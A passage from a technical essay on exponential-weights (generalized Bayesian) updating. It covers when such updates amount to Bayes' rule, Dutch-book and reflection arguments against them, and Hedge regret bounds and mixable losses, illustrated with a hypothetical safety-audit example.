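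Starting from a credence of 0.5 in sigma = 1, with eta = 1, the two rules compare as follows.

| Observation y | Credence in sigma = 1, exponential weights | Credence in sigma = 1, Bayes' rule with the normal model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.499 | 0.666 |
| 1 | 0.407 | 0.579 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.064 |

An observation close to zero should favour the narrower distribution, which concentrates more of its probability there. The exponential-weights update barely changes the odds after such an observation. A(sigma) is twice as large for sigma = 2 as for sigma = 1, so each update is equivalent to doubling the odds of the wider distribution and then applying Bayes' rule.

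More data make this worse. Suppose sigma is 1 and the analyst makes ten observations whose squares average 1, as expected. The loss-based credence in sigma = 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.023, while Bayes' rule with the normal model raises it to 0.960.

### Three hypotheses

With more than two hypotheses, an update can fail to be Bayes' rule even though each pair of hypotheses passes the sign test. Suppose the analyst wants to know how often a safeguard fails and considers three failure rates, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, each with a weight of one third. She sees the result of one trial, coded as 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. The loss is the squared difference between the rate and the result, and eta is 1.

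| Failure rate | exp(−loss) if pass | exp(−loss) if fail | Sum | New weight after a pass | New weight after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.445 | 1.435 | 0.447 | 0.201 |
| 0.5 | 0.779 | 0.779 | 1.558 | 0.352 | 0.352 |
| 0.9 | 0.445 | 0.990 | 1.435 | 0.201 | 0.447 |

The weight of the middle hypothesis rises from 0.333 to 0.352 whichever result occurs. The analyst could predict this rise before the trial, so under Bayes' rule her prior weight should already have included it. With the actual probabilities of a pass (0.9, 0.5 and 0.1), Bayes' rule would leave its weight at 0.333 after either result.

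No other likelihood would work, because no a(x) satisfies all three equations, one for each hypothesis. The only unknowns are a(pass) and a(fail), and the equations for the rates 0.1 and 0.9 both hold only if each unknown equals 1 / 1.435, or 0.697. The sum for the middle hypothesis is then 0.697 × 1.558 = 1.086, but it must equal 1.

Van Fraassen and Halpern's criterion covers any number of hypotheses. They require the prior to be a weighted average of the possible posteriors, with every weight positive. Bayes' rule always meets this requirement, the weights being the overall probabilities of the results. Conversely, if positive weights w(x) average the posteriors back to the prior, then

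P(x | h) = w(x) × (posterior weight of h after x) / (prior weight of h)

defines a likelihood. It sums to one for each hypothesis, and Bayes' rule with it gives the required posteriors. So when the list of possible results is finite, this criterion and the test with a(x) always agree. In the example, no average of 0.352 and 0.352 can equal 0.333.

Unlike in the sign test, the learning rate matters here. With squared error and equal priors, the middle hypothesis gains weight after either result when eta is below about 2.25 and loses weight after either result when eta is above that, falling to 0.269 when eta is 4. At about 2.25 the three sums are equal and the update is exactly Bayes' rule, but the implied likelihood has failure rates of 0.142, 0.5 and 0.858 rather than the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 that the analyst wanted to compare.

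Log losses can also fail to give Bayes' rule if the analyst changes their scale. The phrase "up to scale" in the theorem allows a multiple of the log loss only if the learning rate compensates for it. Suppose she keeps the actual probabilities and uses the log loss but sets eta to 0.5, perhaps because she thinks the trial deserves only half its usual influence. The multipliers are then the square roots of the likelihoods. The middle hypothesis rises to 0.359 after either result, so no likelihood reproduces the update. If she had compared only two of the rates, some likelihood would have reproduced it, because halving D does not change its sign.

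### Having a likelihood and believing it

In the audit example, the losses s and 1 − s are mirror images, so exp(−2s) and exp(−2(1 − s)) have the same sum over the 51 possible scores, about 22.19. The update is therefore Bayes' rule with the likelihoods P(s | H) = exp(−2s) / 22.19 and P(s | not-H) = exp(−2(1 − s)) / 22.19.

Few people would accept these probabilities as a description of audits. If the claim is true and the safeguards will block every attack, the developer still fails 34% of its checks on average and has about a 26% chance of failing more than half of them. If the claim is false, the developer fails 66% of them on average.

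The analyst can get other implied likelihoods by using a(s) to give some scores more weight than others. Any a(s) with a(s) = a(1 − s) will work once she scales it correctly. For example, a(s) can make scores near 0.5 by far the most common, or it can make nearly all developers either pass or fail almost every check. But under not-H the factors exp(−eta × D) must average 1. Since exp(z) is never less than 1 + z, the average of D must be at least zero, and it is strictly positive if D varies. With D = 2s − 1, a developer whose claim is false must therefore fail more than half its checks on average, whatever the learning rate and a(s).

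An analyst might reasonably believe that even developers with weak safeguards pass most checks. In that case, none of the implied likelihoods matches her beliefs, and the update is Bayes' rule only for someone with different opinions about audits.

Economists have studied this difference between a rule fitting some model and a person holding that model. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, compare rules that map each signal directly to a new belief with models in which a person applies Bayes' rule to a possibly mistaken account of the signals. A rule fits at least one such model when the prior meets essentially van Fraassen and Halpern's condition, which Bohren and Hauser call quite mild. Usually many models fit, so they also use the person's forecast of her own future beliefs to single one out.

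The audit analyst can use the same idea to check her own update, by writing down how probable she thinks each score is before she opens the report. Suppose she gives scores of 0.1 and 0.2 probability 1/2 each. Her rule would then take her credence to 0.920 or 0.886, an average of 0.903. If she were following Bayes' rule with her own likelihoods, the average would equal her starting credence of 0.7. So she is not following it, even though the losses pass the sign test over the full range of scores. If her updated credences did average to 0.7 under her forecast, the forecast would determine the likelihood completely, through the equation for P(x | h) above.

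Without such a check, the existence of a likelihood can mean very little. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, show that if nothing restricts what subjects believe about an experiment's design, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating, including behaviour that looks like overconfidence. With the one-sided audit penalty, for example, the analyst's rule passes the sign test if we suppose that she wrongly thought another report was possible, one that would have raised the credence in H.

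Noor and Yang respond by asking why a person might plausibly hold the implied likelihood, and the reason they study is distrust. In their example a text message asks for money, and the sender is either a relative or an acquaintance. A relative sends such a message with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not, and an acquaintance with probabilities 0.0002 and 0.0001. The Bayes factor in favour of need is 2 in both cases. But the message might be a scam, and a scammer asks for money whether or not the supposed sender is in need. If the recipient gives a scam probability 0.1, the Bayes factor is 1.75 for the relative and about 1.001 for the acquaintance. The recipient has applied Bayes' rule to a likelihood she can justify, though someone who knew only the stated probabilities might think she had abandoned the rule.

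Often a person has no such likelihood. *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, a paper in *Theoretical Economics*, points out that a Bayesian must be able to think of every possible signal before receiving one. It gives the example of a patient who is about to read a research paper on her condition and cannot imagine all the results and methods it might contain. The reader of a safety audit may be in a similar position.

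McAlinn and Takanashi call a conditional belief under a joint probability model a "belief posterior", and they apply the term to any update that satisfies their theorem. The theorem does show that a belief posterior needs an implied likelihood. Someone who bets on the output of an update without one, as if it were a belief posterior, can face a guaranteed loss. But an update with an implied likelihood is a belief posterior only for a person who accepts that likelihood. McAlinn and Takanashi's advice on reporting is stricter than their definition, because it requires anyone who presents the output as a belief to state the implied likelihood. For the audit losses, the analyst would have to assert that developers with false safety claims fail, on average, more than half their checks.

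## Whether the result is a credence

The audit analyst starts with a credence of 0.7 in the developer's claim, and updating on a score of 0.2 gives 0.886. If she accepts an implied likelihood, 0.886 is also a credence. Often she accepts no such likelihood, and there are three competing accounts of what the number then represents. Bissiri and colleagues hold that it is a belief about which hypothesis has the lowest expected loss. McAlinn and Takanashi hold that it is a weight in a rule for making decisions. The philosopher Olav Vassend treats it as a judgement of how plausible it is that a hypothesis is the best one available, though the best hypothesis need not be true.

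### A belief about the lowest expected loss

Suppose observations come independently from some unknown distribution. The expected loss of a hypothesis is its average loss over that distribution. Bissiri and colleagues interpret the new weights as a person's uncertainty about which hypothesis has the lowest expected loss. In their median example, the value with the lowest expected loss is the median, so a belief about which value has the lowest expected loss is a belief about the median.

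This account has an advantage when every hypothesis is false. A statistician who fits a normal curve to real data usually knows that no normal curve is exactly right. If her posterior gives the probability that each curve is the true one, every probability should be zero. Under the log loss, the curve with the lowest expected loss is the one closest to the actual distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. She can be uncertain about which curve that is without believing any of them is true.

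The update selects the new distribution by minimising a quantity, and it is not obvious that a distribution chosen this way expresses a belief. Bissiri and colleagues argue that if one distribution over the hypotheses has a lower expected loss than another under the actual distribution of the data, we would clearly prefer it as a statement of belief. Nobody knows the actual distribution of the data, so they use the observed loss instead and add the divergence penalty.

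The preference they appeal to is a poor guide to honest belief. Suppose the analyst has credence 0.6 that hypothesis A has the lower expected loss and 0.4 that B does, and that the gap is 1 in either case. If she reports a weight of q on A, she expects an excess loss of

0.6 × (1 − q) + 0.4 × q = 0.6 − 0.2q

which is lowest at q = 1. By this standard she should report certainty in A, although her credence is only 0.6. Under the squared distance that Leitgeb and Pettigrew use, her best report would be 0.6. In Bissiri and colleagues' derivation, only the divergence penalty makes an intermediate weight optimal, and the comparison of expected losses gives no reason to think that this particular weight matches what she ought to believe.

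### A weight in a decision rule

McAlinn and Takanashi accept that the update is an optimal choice but deny that it is generally a belief. In their account, a belief posterior comes from a person's preferences among gambles on an unknown state of the world. Bayes' rule is the only update that keeps her later choices consistent with her earlier plans. A decision posterior is a randomised rule for choosing an action. Taken literally, a weight of 0.886 on H is the probability with which the analyst should act on H, rather than the probability that H is true.

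Ordinary expected-utility theory gives her no reason to choose at random. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the theory from a few axioms. The important one here is independence, which says that if she prefers q to r, she must still prefer q when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. The axioms imply that the value of a randomised choice is the average value of its actions, weighted by their probabilities. An average can't exceed its largest member, so she should put all the weight on the best action, unless several tie. In the audit example, the expected loss of a weight q on H is 0.8 − 0.6q, a straight line that is lowest at q = 1.

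Someone who settles on 0.886 therefore violates independence. With eta = 2, expected loss plus penalty is 0.378 for certainty in H and 0.380 for staying at 0.7, so she slightly prefers certainty. Mixing each option half and half with certainty leaves the first at 1 and moves the second to 0.85. Independence requires her to prefer 1 again, but she prefers 0.85 because its total is only 0.321. McAlinn and Takanashi conclude that an intermediate posterior needs nonlinear preferences, with a separate penalty for departing from a starting distribution. That starting distribution is then a default rule, and need not be what anyone believed beforehand.

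This argument leaves open whether the output is a belief. An ordinary Bayesian with a credence of 0.886 uses it to compare actions, but she didn't obtain it by maximising expected utility over possible credences either. The degeneracy result, as McAlinn and Takanashi call it, rules out only one way of defending the update as a choice. Their case against calling the output a belief depends on the other theorem, that without an implied likelihood there is no joint probability model for the posterior to be conditional on.

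### The normalising constant

Under Bayes' rule, the analyst divides by a total, which is the probability that her model gave to the data. The ratio of two models' totals is the Bayes factor between them. McAlinn and Takanashi show that it is wrong to treat the total in the exponential-weights update the same way, as some statisticians do. Adding an amount c to every loss multiplies that total by exp(−eta × c) but leaves the new weights unchanged.

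Suppose one analyst uses the plain share of failed checks, 0.2, and a colleague weights the checks by severity and gets 0.3. Both use eta = 2 and start from 0.7.

| | Plain score, 0.2 | Severity-weighted score, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of H and not-H | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Total | 0.530 | 0.458 |
| New weight of H | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Losses after subtracting the smaller one | 0 and 0.6 | 0 and 0.4 |
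| Total after subtracting | 0.790 | 0.835 |
| New weight of H after subtracting | 0.886 | 0.839 |

With the original losses, the ratio of the totals is 1.16 in favour of the plain score. If only the colleague subtracts the smaller loss, perhaps because his software does so to avoid rounding errors, the ratio falls to 0.63 and favours the severity-weighted score, although neither weight on H has changed.

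The two could agree to always subtract the smallest loss. McAlinn and Takanashi consider this convention and object that it removes the information about how well each model's best hypothesis fits. The table supports their objection. After subtraction, the severity-weighted score has the larger total only because it separates H from not-H less sharply. A useless score that gave both hypotheses the same loss would have a total of 1, the highest possible.

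(McAlinn and Takanashi also claim that multiplying the loss by a number and dividing eta by the same number changes the total. It does not, since the total depends only on their product.)

The objection has less force when the competing hypotheses share a loss function. Bissiri and colleagues used data on 918 colon cancer patients to calculate what they call general Bayes factors for 15,608 genetic markers, comparing the hypothesis that a marker affects survival with the hypothesis that it doesn't. Both hypotheses use the same loss, which depends only on the order of events, so anything added to it cancels in the Bayes factor. The update multiplies the odds that the marker affects survival by this factor, which still depends on the scale of the loss. They fixed the scale by taking the loss from a partial likelihood and setting the learning rate to 1.

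To compare models with different losses, McAlinn and Takanashi recommend scoring the models' forecasts of later data with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters no incentive to misreport their probabilities. Adding a constant to the losses cannot affect this comparison because it doesn't change the forecasts.

### Vassend's two rules

In *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference*, Vassend (2019) also starts from cases where no hypothesis is true. A forecaster might want the hypothesis whose largest error on future data will be smallest. This is generally not the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, so the likelihood is the wrong measure of evidence for this purpose. Vassend writes Ev[E|H] for any measure, suited to the purpose at hand, of how strongly evidence E favours hypothesis H, and uses "credibility" for the plausibility that H is the best of the hypotheses.

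He first argues that credibilities should obey the probability axioms. The ideal assignment gives 1 to the best hypothesis and 0 to the rest. If an assignment violates the axioms, some probability distribution is closer to the ideal whichever hypothesis is best. For example, weights of 0.7 on H and 0.5 on not-H sum to more than one, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are closer to the ideal by squared distance whether H or not-H is best. The argument assumes that exactly one hypothesis is best.

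Vassend then divides updating into two steps: combining the old credibility with the evidence, and making the results sum to one. He requires that the combination not depend on the order or grouping of the evidence, and that the impact of one evidential score not depend on the impact of another. He states these requirements mathematically and concludes from them that scores must either add or multiply. The second step must then rescale the results if scores multiply, or shift them all by the same amount if scores add.

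The choice between the two depends on Regularity, the principle that evidence should never take a hypothesis to zero unless it logically refutes it. A person who wants the truth, or the hypothesis closest to it, should accept Regularity because her evidence might be misleading. She should use what Vassend calls inferential updating:

new weight of H = old weight of H × Ev[E|H] / total

This update is Bayes' rule when Ev is the likelihood, and the exponential-weights update when Ev is exp(−eta × loss). Since any positive Ev has a logarithm, the exponential-weights update can reproduce inferential updating for any single piece of evidence. The difference appears with several pieces, because Vassend lets the score for a second report depend on the first. An exact repeat of an audit can then have a score of 1 under both hypotheses, so it need not count twice.

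Someone who only wants good forecasts may prefer to drop bad hypotheses altogether. Predictive updating lets her do so:

new weight of H = old weight of H + Ev[E|H] + d

The term d is the same for every hypothesis and makes the weights sum to one. Any weight that would be negative becomes zero, and the rule sets as few weights to zero as possible. Suppose three forecasting models start with equal weights and have errors of 1, 2 and 6 metres, and let Ev be −0.15 times the error. Predictive updating gives them weights of 0.575, 0.425 and 0. Exponential weighting with a learning rate of 0.15 gives 0.429, 0.369 and 0.202, so the worst model would still have about a fifth of the weight in a pooled forecast. Vassend has not tested whether predictive updating forecasts better in practice, which he calls an empirical question.

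The argument for the two rules has gaps. Vassend's version of the requirement about impact is that the combining function have a constant mixed second derivative. The function x + y + xy meets this condition and his others, but it is neither a sum nor a product. Regularity excludes it because it can produce negative weights, so the argument for inferential updating still holds, but predictive updating is not the only alternative. Predictive updating can also violate his requirement that order not matter. When Ev is −eta/2 times the loss, predictive updating is the squared-distance rule, whose result can depend on which audit comes first.

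Vassend also criticises Bissiri and colleagues for applying decision theory to probabilities that cannot be ordinary credences in the truth of a hypothesis. But he agrees that a person without a likelihood can have a meaningful probability, as long as she says what the hypotheses are supposed to be best at.

### A bet against the update

A bet can test whether someone is treating the output as a credence. With the three failure rates 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, squared-error losses raise the weight of the middle rate from 0.333 to 0.352 whether the safeguard passes or fails its trial. Suppose a ticket pays £1,000 if the failure rate is 0.5. Before the trial, the analyst considers £333.33 a fair price and sells the ticket to a bookmaker. After the trial, she considers £351.81 fair and buys it back. She now has no stake in the failure rate and has lost £18.48. She loses the same amount with either result,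 so the bookmaker doesn't need to know the result in advance or how probable she thought a pass was.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to a passing remark by Frank Ramsey about people whose degrees of belief violate the probability axioms. Later philosophers extended it to sets of bets made at different times, called diachronic Dutch books, to defend conditionalisation. Conditionalisation is the rule that, on learning E, a person's new credence in H should equal her old credence in H given E.

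The loss also shows a violation of van Fraassen's reflection principle, which he proposed in a paper called "Belief and the Will". If P is a person's present credence and Pnew her later one, the principle requires

P(H | Pnew(H) = r) = r

The analyst's present credence in a claim, conditional on her later credence in it being r, should be r. She is certain that her later credence in the middle rate will be 0.352, so her present credence in it should already be 0.352.

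Reflection is controversial as a general principle. According to van Fraassen (1995), the critics' main counterexamples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would impair his judgement. It would be foolish to adopt now an opinion one expects to form while impaired. Van Fraassen defended a more general version without relying on Dutch books. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* proposes a stricter test, under which an agent is incoherent only if she would accept bets that lose under any interpretation of the claims involved. On that test, the argument for the probability axioms succeeds, the argument for Reflection fails, and the status of the argument for conditionalisation remains open.

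The analyst can't use Ulysses' excuse, because she chose her update rule herself and regards 0.352 as the correct response to either result. She therefore has no reason to wait for the trial before adopting it. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) supports this criticism by separating Reflection from conditionalisation. It argues that, if people are not assumed to be infallible, someone who violates Reflection but obeys conditionalisation and the probability axioms is not open to a sure loss, while someone who follows any other update rule still is.

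That result applies to a person who has credences about the evidence as well as the hypotheses. Suppose the audit analyst thinks a score of 0.2 has probability 0.5 if H is true and 0.4 if H is false. Her overall probability for that score is 0.47, and her credence in H given the score is 0.35 / 0.47 = 0.745. If she updated using her losses, she would get 0.886 instead. A bookmaker can exploit the difference in three steps.

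1. Before the audit, she sells him a ticket that pays £1 if H is true, for £0.745. If the score is not 0.2, they cancel the sale and she returns the money.
2. She also pays him £0.066 for a ticket that pays £0.141 if the score is 0.2. This is a fair price by her own probabilities.
3. If the score is 0.2, she buys back the first ticket for £0.886.

If the score is 0.2, she loses £0.141 on the first ticket and receives £0.141 from the second, so her net loss is the £0.066 she paid for the second ticket. With any other score, she loses the same £0.066. The audit losses pass the sign test, so they have implied likelihoods, but that doesn't protect her because those likelihoods aren't hers.

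If the analyst has no probabilities for the audit scores, the bookmaker cannot construct the second bet or work out a fair price for a cancellable ticket. Trading tickets on H before and after the audit doesn't guarantee him a profit either, since some scores would raise her credence and others would lower it. So the sure-loss argument is strongest against loss functions without an implied likelihood, such as squared error on the three failure rates. Against the audit loss functions, it works only if the analyst has probabilities for the scores.

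The argument has even less force when nobody has listed the possible results in advance. If an expert volunteers that a quantity is close to zero, as in Bissiri and colleagues' example, there may be no agreed list of what else the expert could have said. Nobody can then predict that every possible statement would move the credence the same way. Audit scores, however, have a known range from 0 to 1.

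### Refusing the bet

McAlinn and Takanashi's account suggests the reply that the weights belong to a rule for choosing among hypotheses and are not betting odds, so someone who understands them this way doesn't have to sell at 0.333 or buy at 0.352. One can also question the argument itself. Christensen (1996) notes that many people think conclusions about rational belief don't follow from betting losses, partly because no bookmaker both knows their degrees of belief and can make them bet.

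Vassend's position is harder to defend with this reply, because he takes a credibility to express how plausible it is that a hypothesis is best. He observes that the usual Dutch book arguments for Bayes' rule do not extend to other measures of evidence, since they require the likelihood and prior to form a joint distribution. He therefore needs another argument for inferential updating. But the bet on the three failure rates uses no likelihood, so it still counts against his update. It also counts against Bissiri and colleagues, because they call the output subjective belief.

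Refusing the bet avoids the loss, but then the analyst can't use the number for much of what she wanted from a credence. Suppose deploying the system brings a benefit of 1 if H is true and a harm of 9 if it is false. She should deploy if her credence in H is above 0.9, the point at which the expected benefit equals the expected harm. If 0.886 were her credence, she should not deploy, but if it is only a decision weight, she can't use it to work out which side of the threshold she is on, because the calculation requires the probability that H is true.

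This problem can arise without a bookmaker. The consequences of deployment, insurance and a contract that pays out if the safeguards fail all depend on H, so anyone who uses the weight as a probability when making any of these decisions is in effect betting on it. She also began with a credence of 0.7, and if 0.886 is only a decision weight, she still needs to know what her credence should be now that she has read the audit.

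Decision weights are more useful when the hypotheses are courses of action. A forecaster may divide her trust among several models without caring which is true, and an investor may divide his money among several funds. A loss that measures how each model or fund has performed is then directly relevant to the decision.

### What the credence is about

The more audits the analyst reads, the more her conclusion depends on the average loss. After n audits with learning rate eta,

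log-odds of H = starting log-odds − eta × n × (average D)

If the audits are independent and come from the same distribution, the average of D approaches its expected value as n grows. The credence in H then approaches 1 if that value is negative and 0 if it is positive, so the weights concentrate on whichever hypothesis has the lower average loss. Bissiri and colleagues see this as the purpose of the update, and it is right for a median, which is defined as the value with the lowest expected loss.

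The safety claim, by contrast, is true or false whatever the auditors report. Since D = 2s − 1, H has the lower average loss whenever the average score is below 0.5. Suppose H is false but lenient auditors give scores that average 0.4. Then D averages −0.2, and with eta = 2 the log-odds of H rise by 0.4 per audit on average. Ten audits add 4 to the log-odds, which raises a credence of 0.5 to about 0.982, and twenty raise it to 0.9997. If H is true but severe auditors give scores that average 0.6, ten audits lower the credence from 0.5 to 0.018.

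A smaller learning rate only delays this. With eta = 0.2, ten lenient audits raise the credence from 0.5 to 0.599, and a hundred raise it to 0.982.

Bayes' rule with the correct likelihoods avoids the problem. If H is false, the average of D under the log loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the scores' distribution under not-H from their distribution under H. This is positive unless the two distributions are the same, so on average the evidence counts against H. An invented loss does not guarantee this. The audit losses, for example, favour the truth in the long run only if scores average below 0.5 when H is true and above 0.5 when it is false.

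A defender of Bissiri and colleagues could answer that 0.982 is a reasonable credence in a different claim, that H has the lower expected loss. In the audit case, this means that the auditors' long-run average score is below 0.5. But how well the scores support that claim depends on how much they vary, and the update uses only their sum. Ten scores of exactly 0.4 give 0.982, and so do five scores of 0.1 and five of 0.7. In the second case the average is just one standard error below 0.5, so the long-run average could easily be above it. The same learning rate can't give a sensible credence in both cases.

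If the analyst wants a credence in H itself, she can move the neutral score. Suppose she knows that developers' scores average 0.1 when claims like this one are true and 0.4 when they are false. With D = 2s − 0.5, the neutral score is 0.25, and each lenient audit of a developer with a false claim lowers the log-odds by 0.6 on average. She needs much less information than a full likelihood requires, because she only has to place the neutral score somewhere between the two averages. But she still needs to know something about how auditors scored developers whose claims later proved false.

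## What exponential weights guarantee without a likelihood

Exponential weights have a second justification that doesn't treat them as beliefs. It comes from online prediction, also known as prediction with expert advice, where the method began. The forecaster tries to do almost as well as the best of several experts, each of which can be a person, a model or a hypothesis. The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the data arise, so the losses may be independent draws, follow a trend, or come from an opponent who knows the method and wants to defeat it.

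### Hedge and regret

Hedge is the name that Freund and Schapire gave to exponential weighting over repeated rounds. The forecaster gives each of N hypotheses a starting weight of 1/N and chooses a learning rate eta. Each round then has three steps:

1. She commits to her current weights.
2. She observes the loss of every hypothesis. Her own loss is the average of these losses, using her weights.
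3. She applies the exponential-weights update.

Her regret is her total loss minus that of the hypothesis with the lowest total loss, which she can identify only after the last round.

Suppose the analyst starts with equal weights on H and not-H, uses the audit losses s and 1 − s with eta = 2, and receives three audits.

| Audit score | Weight on H before | Her loss | Weight on H after |
|---|---|---|---|
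| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.769 |
| 0.4 | 0.769 | 0.446 | 0.832 |
| 0.7 | 0.832 | 0.633 | 0.690 |

Her total loss is 1.579. H has a total of 1.3 and not-H a total of 1.7, so her regret is 0.279.

Follow-the-Leader is a simpler strategy that puts all the weight on the hypothesis with the smallest total loss so far. It is the limit of Hedge as eta goes to infinity. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) describes the kind of sequence on which it does badly. In the audit example, suppose the first score is 0.4 and the next nine alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1. The current leader then has a loss of 1 in every round after the first, so Follow-the-Leader's total is 9.5, while not-H's is only 4.6. Hedge with eta = 0.74 has a total of about 5.76, because its weights never move far from one half.

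### Proof of the bound

For losses between 0 and 1, N hypotheses and T rounds, Hedge satisfies

regret ≤ ln(N)/eta + eta × T/8

where ln is the natural logarithm. The proof tracks one quantity. Let W(t) be the sum over all hypotheses of (1/N) × exp(−eta × total loss after t rounds), so that W(0) = 1. If p(h) is the weight of hypothesis h at the start of round t and l(h) is its loss in that round, then

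W(t) / W(t − 1) = sum over h of p(h) × exp(−eta × l(h))

Let a be the forecaster's loss in the round, which is the average of the l(h). By Hoeffding's lemma, the logarithm of the right side is at most −eta × a + eta²/8. As a function of eta, this logarithm equals 0 at eta = 0 and has slope −a there. Its second derivative is always the variance of the losses under some set of weights. Since the losses lie between 0 and 1, that variance is at most 1/4, so the curvature adds at most (eta²/2) × (1/4) = eta²/8.

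Adding up the T rounds gives

ln W(T) ≤ −eta × (her total loss) + eta² × T/8

W(T) is also at least as large as any one of its terms, including the term for the best hypothesis, so

ln W(T) ≥ −ln(N) − eta × (best total loss)

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by eta gives the bound.

The first term, ln(N)/eta, comes from starting with equal weights, and a higher rate reduces it by moving weight to the best hypothesis faster. The second, eta × T/8, comes from reacting to losses that later rounds may reverse, and a higher rate increases it. If the starting weights are unequal, the same proof works with ln(1/p) in place of ln(N), where p is the starting weight of the comparison hypothesis. Reid and colleagues interpret ln(1/p) as the divergence of the starting weights from certainty in the best hypothesis. An analyst who gives H a starting weight of 0.7 therefore has a tighter guarantee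 relative to H, where ln(1/0.7) = 0.357, than relative to not-H, where ln(1/0.3) = 1.204.

### The best fixed rate

Setting the derivative of the bound to zero gives −ln(N)/eta² + T/8 = 0, so the best fixed rate is

eta = √(8 × ln(N) / T)

The two terms are then equal, and their sum is √(T × ln(N) / 2). With two hypotheses the values are as follows.

| Rounds T | Best fixed rate | Bound on regret | Bound per round |
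|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 1.86 | 0.186 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 5.89 | 0.059 |
| 1,000 | 0.074 | 18.62 | 0.019 |

Total regret can keep growing, but regret per round shrinks towards zero. Keeping eta at 2 for 100 rounds would give a bound of 25.35 instead of 5.89. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) concludes more generally that a lower learning rate helps when there are many rounds and a higher one helps when there are many options. When N and T are both large, no other method can guarantee noticeably less regret than Hedge at its best rate.

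The best rate also depends on the units of the loss. If losses run from 0 to B instead of 0 to 1, the best rate is √(8 × ln(N) / (B² × T)), as *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) sets out, and the bound is B times as large. Recording losses as percentages instead of fractions therefore means dividing eta by 100, which leaves the weights unchanged.

To use this formula, she has to know T in advance. If she doesn't, she can guess a number of rounds and start again with double that number whenever she reaches it. Alternatively, she can let the rate fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds so far. *From Many Models, One* (2025) applies fixed and falling rates to the weighting of macroeconomic forecasting models.

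This rate is designed for the worst sequence of losses. Someone who wants intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time may need a different rate.

### Log loss and the Bayesian mixture

With log loss, the bound doesn't grow with T. Each hypothesis gives a probability to every possible result of the next round, and the forecaster predicts with the weighted average of these probabilities, using her current weights. She updates with eta = 1, so her weights are the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and her forecast is called the Bayesian mixture.

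Her log loss in round t is minus the logarithm of the average probability, which is exactly −ln(W(t)/W(t − 1)). Hoeffding's lemma is no longer needed, so the term eta × T/8 disappears. Her total loss over all rounds is −ln W(T), which is at most the best total plus ln(N), so her regret is at most ln(N) for any number of rounds.

For example, a mixture starts with equal weights on the three failure rates for a safeguard, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the safeguard then fails once in ten trials. The rate of 0.1 gives this sequence a probability of 0.0387, for a total log loss of 3.251, while the mixture gives it a probability of 0.0132, for a total of 4.325. The regret is 1.074, just under ln(3) = 1.099.

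The bound holds even if all three rates are wrong or the trials affect one another, but it only compares the mixture's predictions with those of the best of the three. Conclusions about the truth need an extra assumption. Foster and Rakhlin show that if one of the hypotheses gives the correct probabilities in every round, the expected total Kullback–Leibler divergence between those probabilities and the forecasts is also at most ln(N). Under that assumption, forecasts do have to be close to the true probabilities to predict well.

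### Mixable losses

Log loss is not the only loss with a constant bound. A loss is eta-mixable if, for any weights p and any predictions by the hypotheses, the forecaster can find a single prediction whose loss satisfies

loss on x ≤ −(1/eta) × ln(sum over h of p(h) × exp(−eta × l(h, x)))

for every possible result x. The right side is called the mix loss. It never exceeds the weighted average of the hypotheses' losses, so the condition is demanding: one prediction has to do at least slightly better than that average whenever the hypotheses' losses differ.

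If such a prediction always exists, the proof for log loss still works and regret is at most ln(N)/eta. This bound does not grow with T, so the forecaster has no reason to lower the rate as rounds accumulate. The highest rate for which the loss is mixable gives the smallest bound. Vovk also proved the converse, that a constant bound is possible only for mixable losses. For yes-or-no results, *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) states that no strategy can guarantee the bound ln(N)/eta unless the loss is mixable at that eta.

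Mixability has a geometric meaning when there are two possible results, such as pass and fail. Each possible prediction is a point with coordinates exp(−eta × loss if pass) and exp(−eta × loss if fail). Averaging these points over the hypotheses gives a point between them. If the curve of predictions bulges outwards, some single prediction is at least as good as the average in both coordinates. *The Geometry of Mixability* (2023) expresses this as a condition on the curve's curvature.

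The Brier score is the best-known mixable loss apart from log loss. It is the sum, over the possible results, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the result that occurred and 0 for the others. *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (2007) proves that it is mixable and applies the resulting method to football and tennis matches. The mixability condition holds exactly when eta is at most 1, as Zhdanov and Kalnishkan recount in *Linear Probability Forecasting* (2010). If there are two possible results and only the probability of one is scored, the loss is halved and the limit on eta rises to 2. Many researchers prefer the Brier score to log loss because log loss is infinite when a forecaster gives probability zero to something that happens. *The fundamental nature of the log loss function* (2015) notes that this often occurs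 on large test sets.

The weighted average of the forecasts can have a higher loss than the mix loss, so a different prediction is sometimes needed. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight and put the chance of failure at 0.1 and 0.5. With squared error and eta = 2, the mix loss is 0.116 if the safeguard passes and 0.455 if it fails. The average forecast, 0.3, has a loss of 0.49 after a failure, which exceeds the mix loss. When there are two possible results, Zhdanov and Kalnishkan use a formula that Vovk suggested. It subtracts the mix loss for a failure from the mix loss for a pass, halves the result and adds 1/2. This gives a prediction of 0.330, which has a loss of 0.109 after a pass and 0.449 after a failure, both below the mix loss.

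With the three failure rates and squared error, a bookmaker could make a sure profit from an analyst who treated her weights as credences. But with eta = 2 and suitably chosen predictions, her total squared error over any number of trials exceeds that of the best rate by at most ln(3)/2 = 0.549. The two results are compatible because the bookmaker's bets are on which failure rate is correct, while the regret bound covers only her forecasts of the trials.

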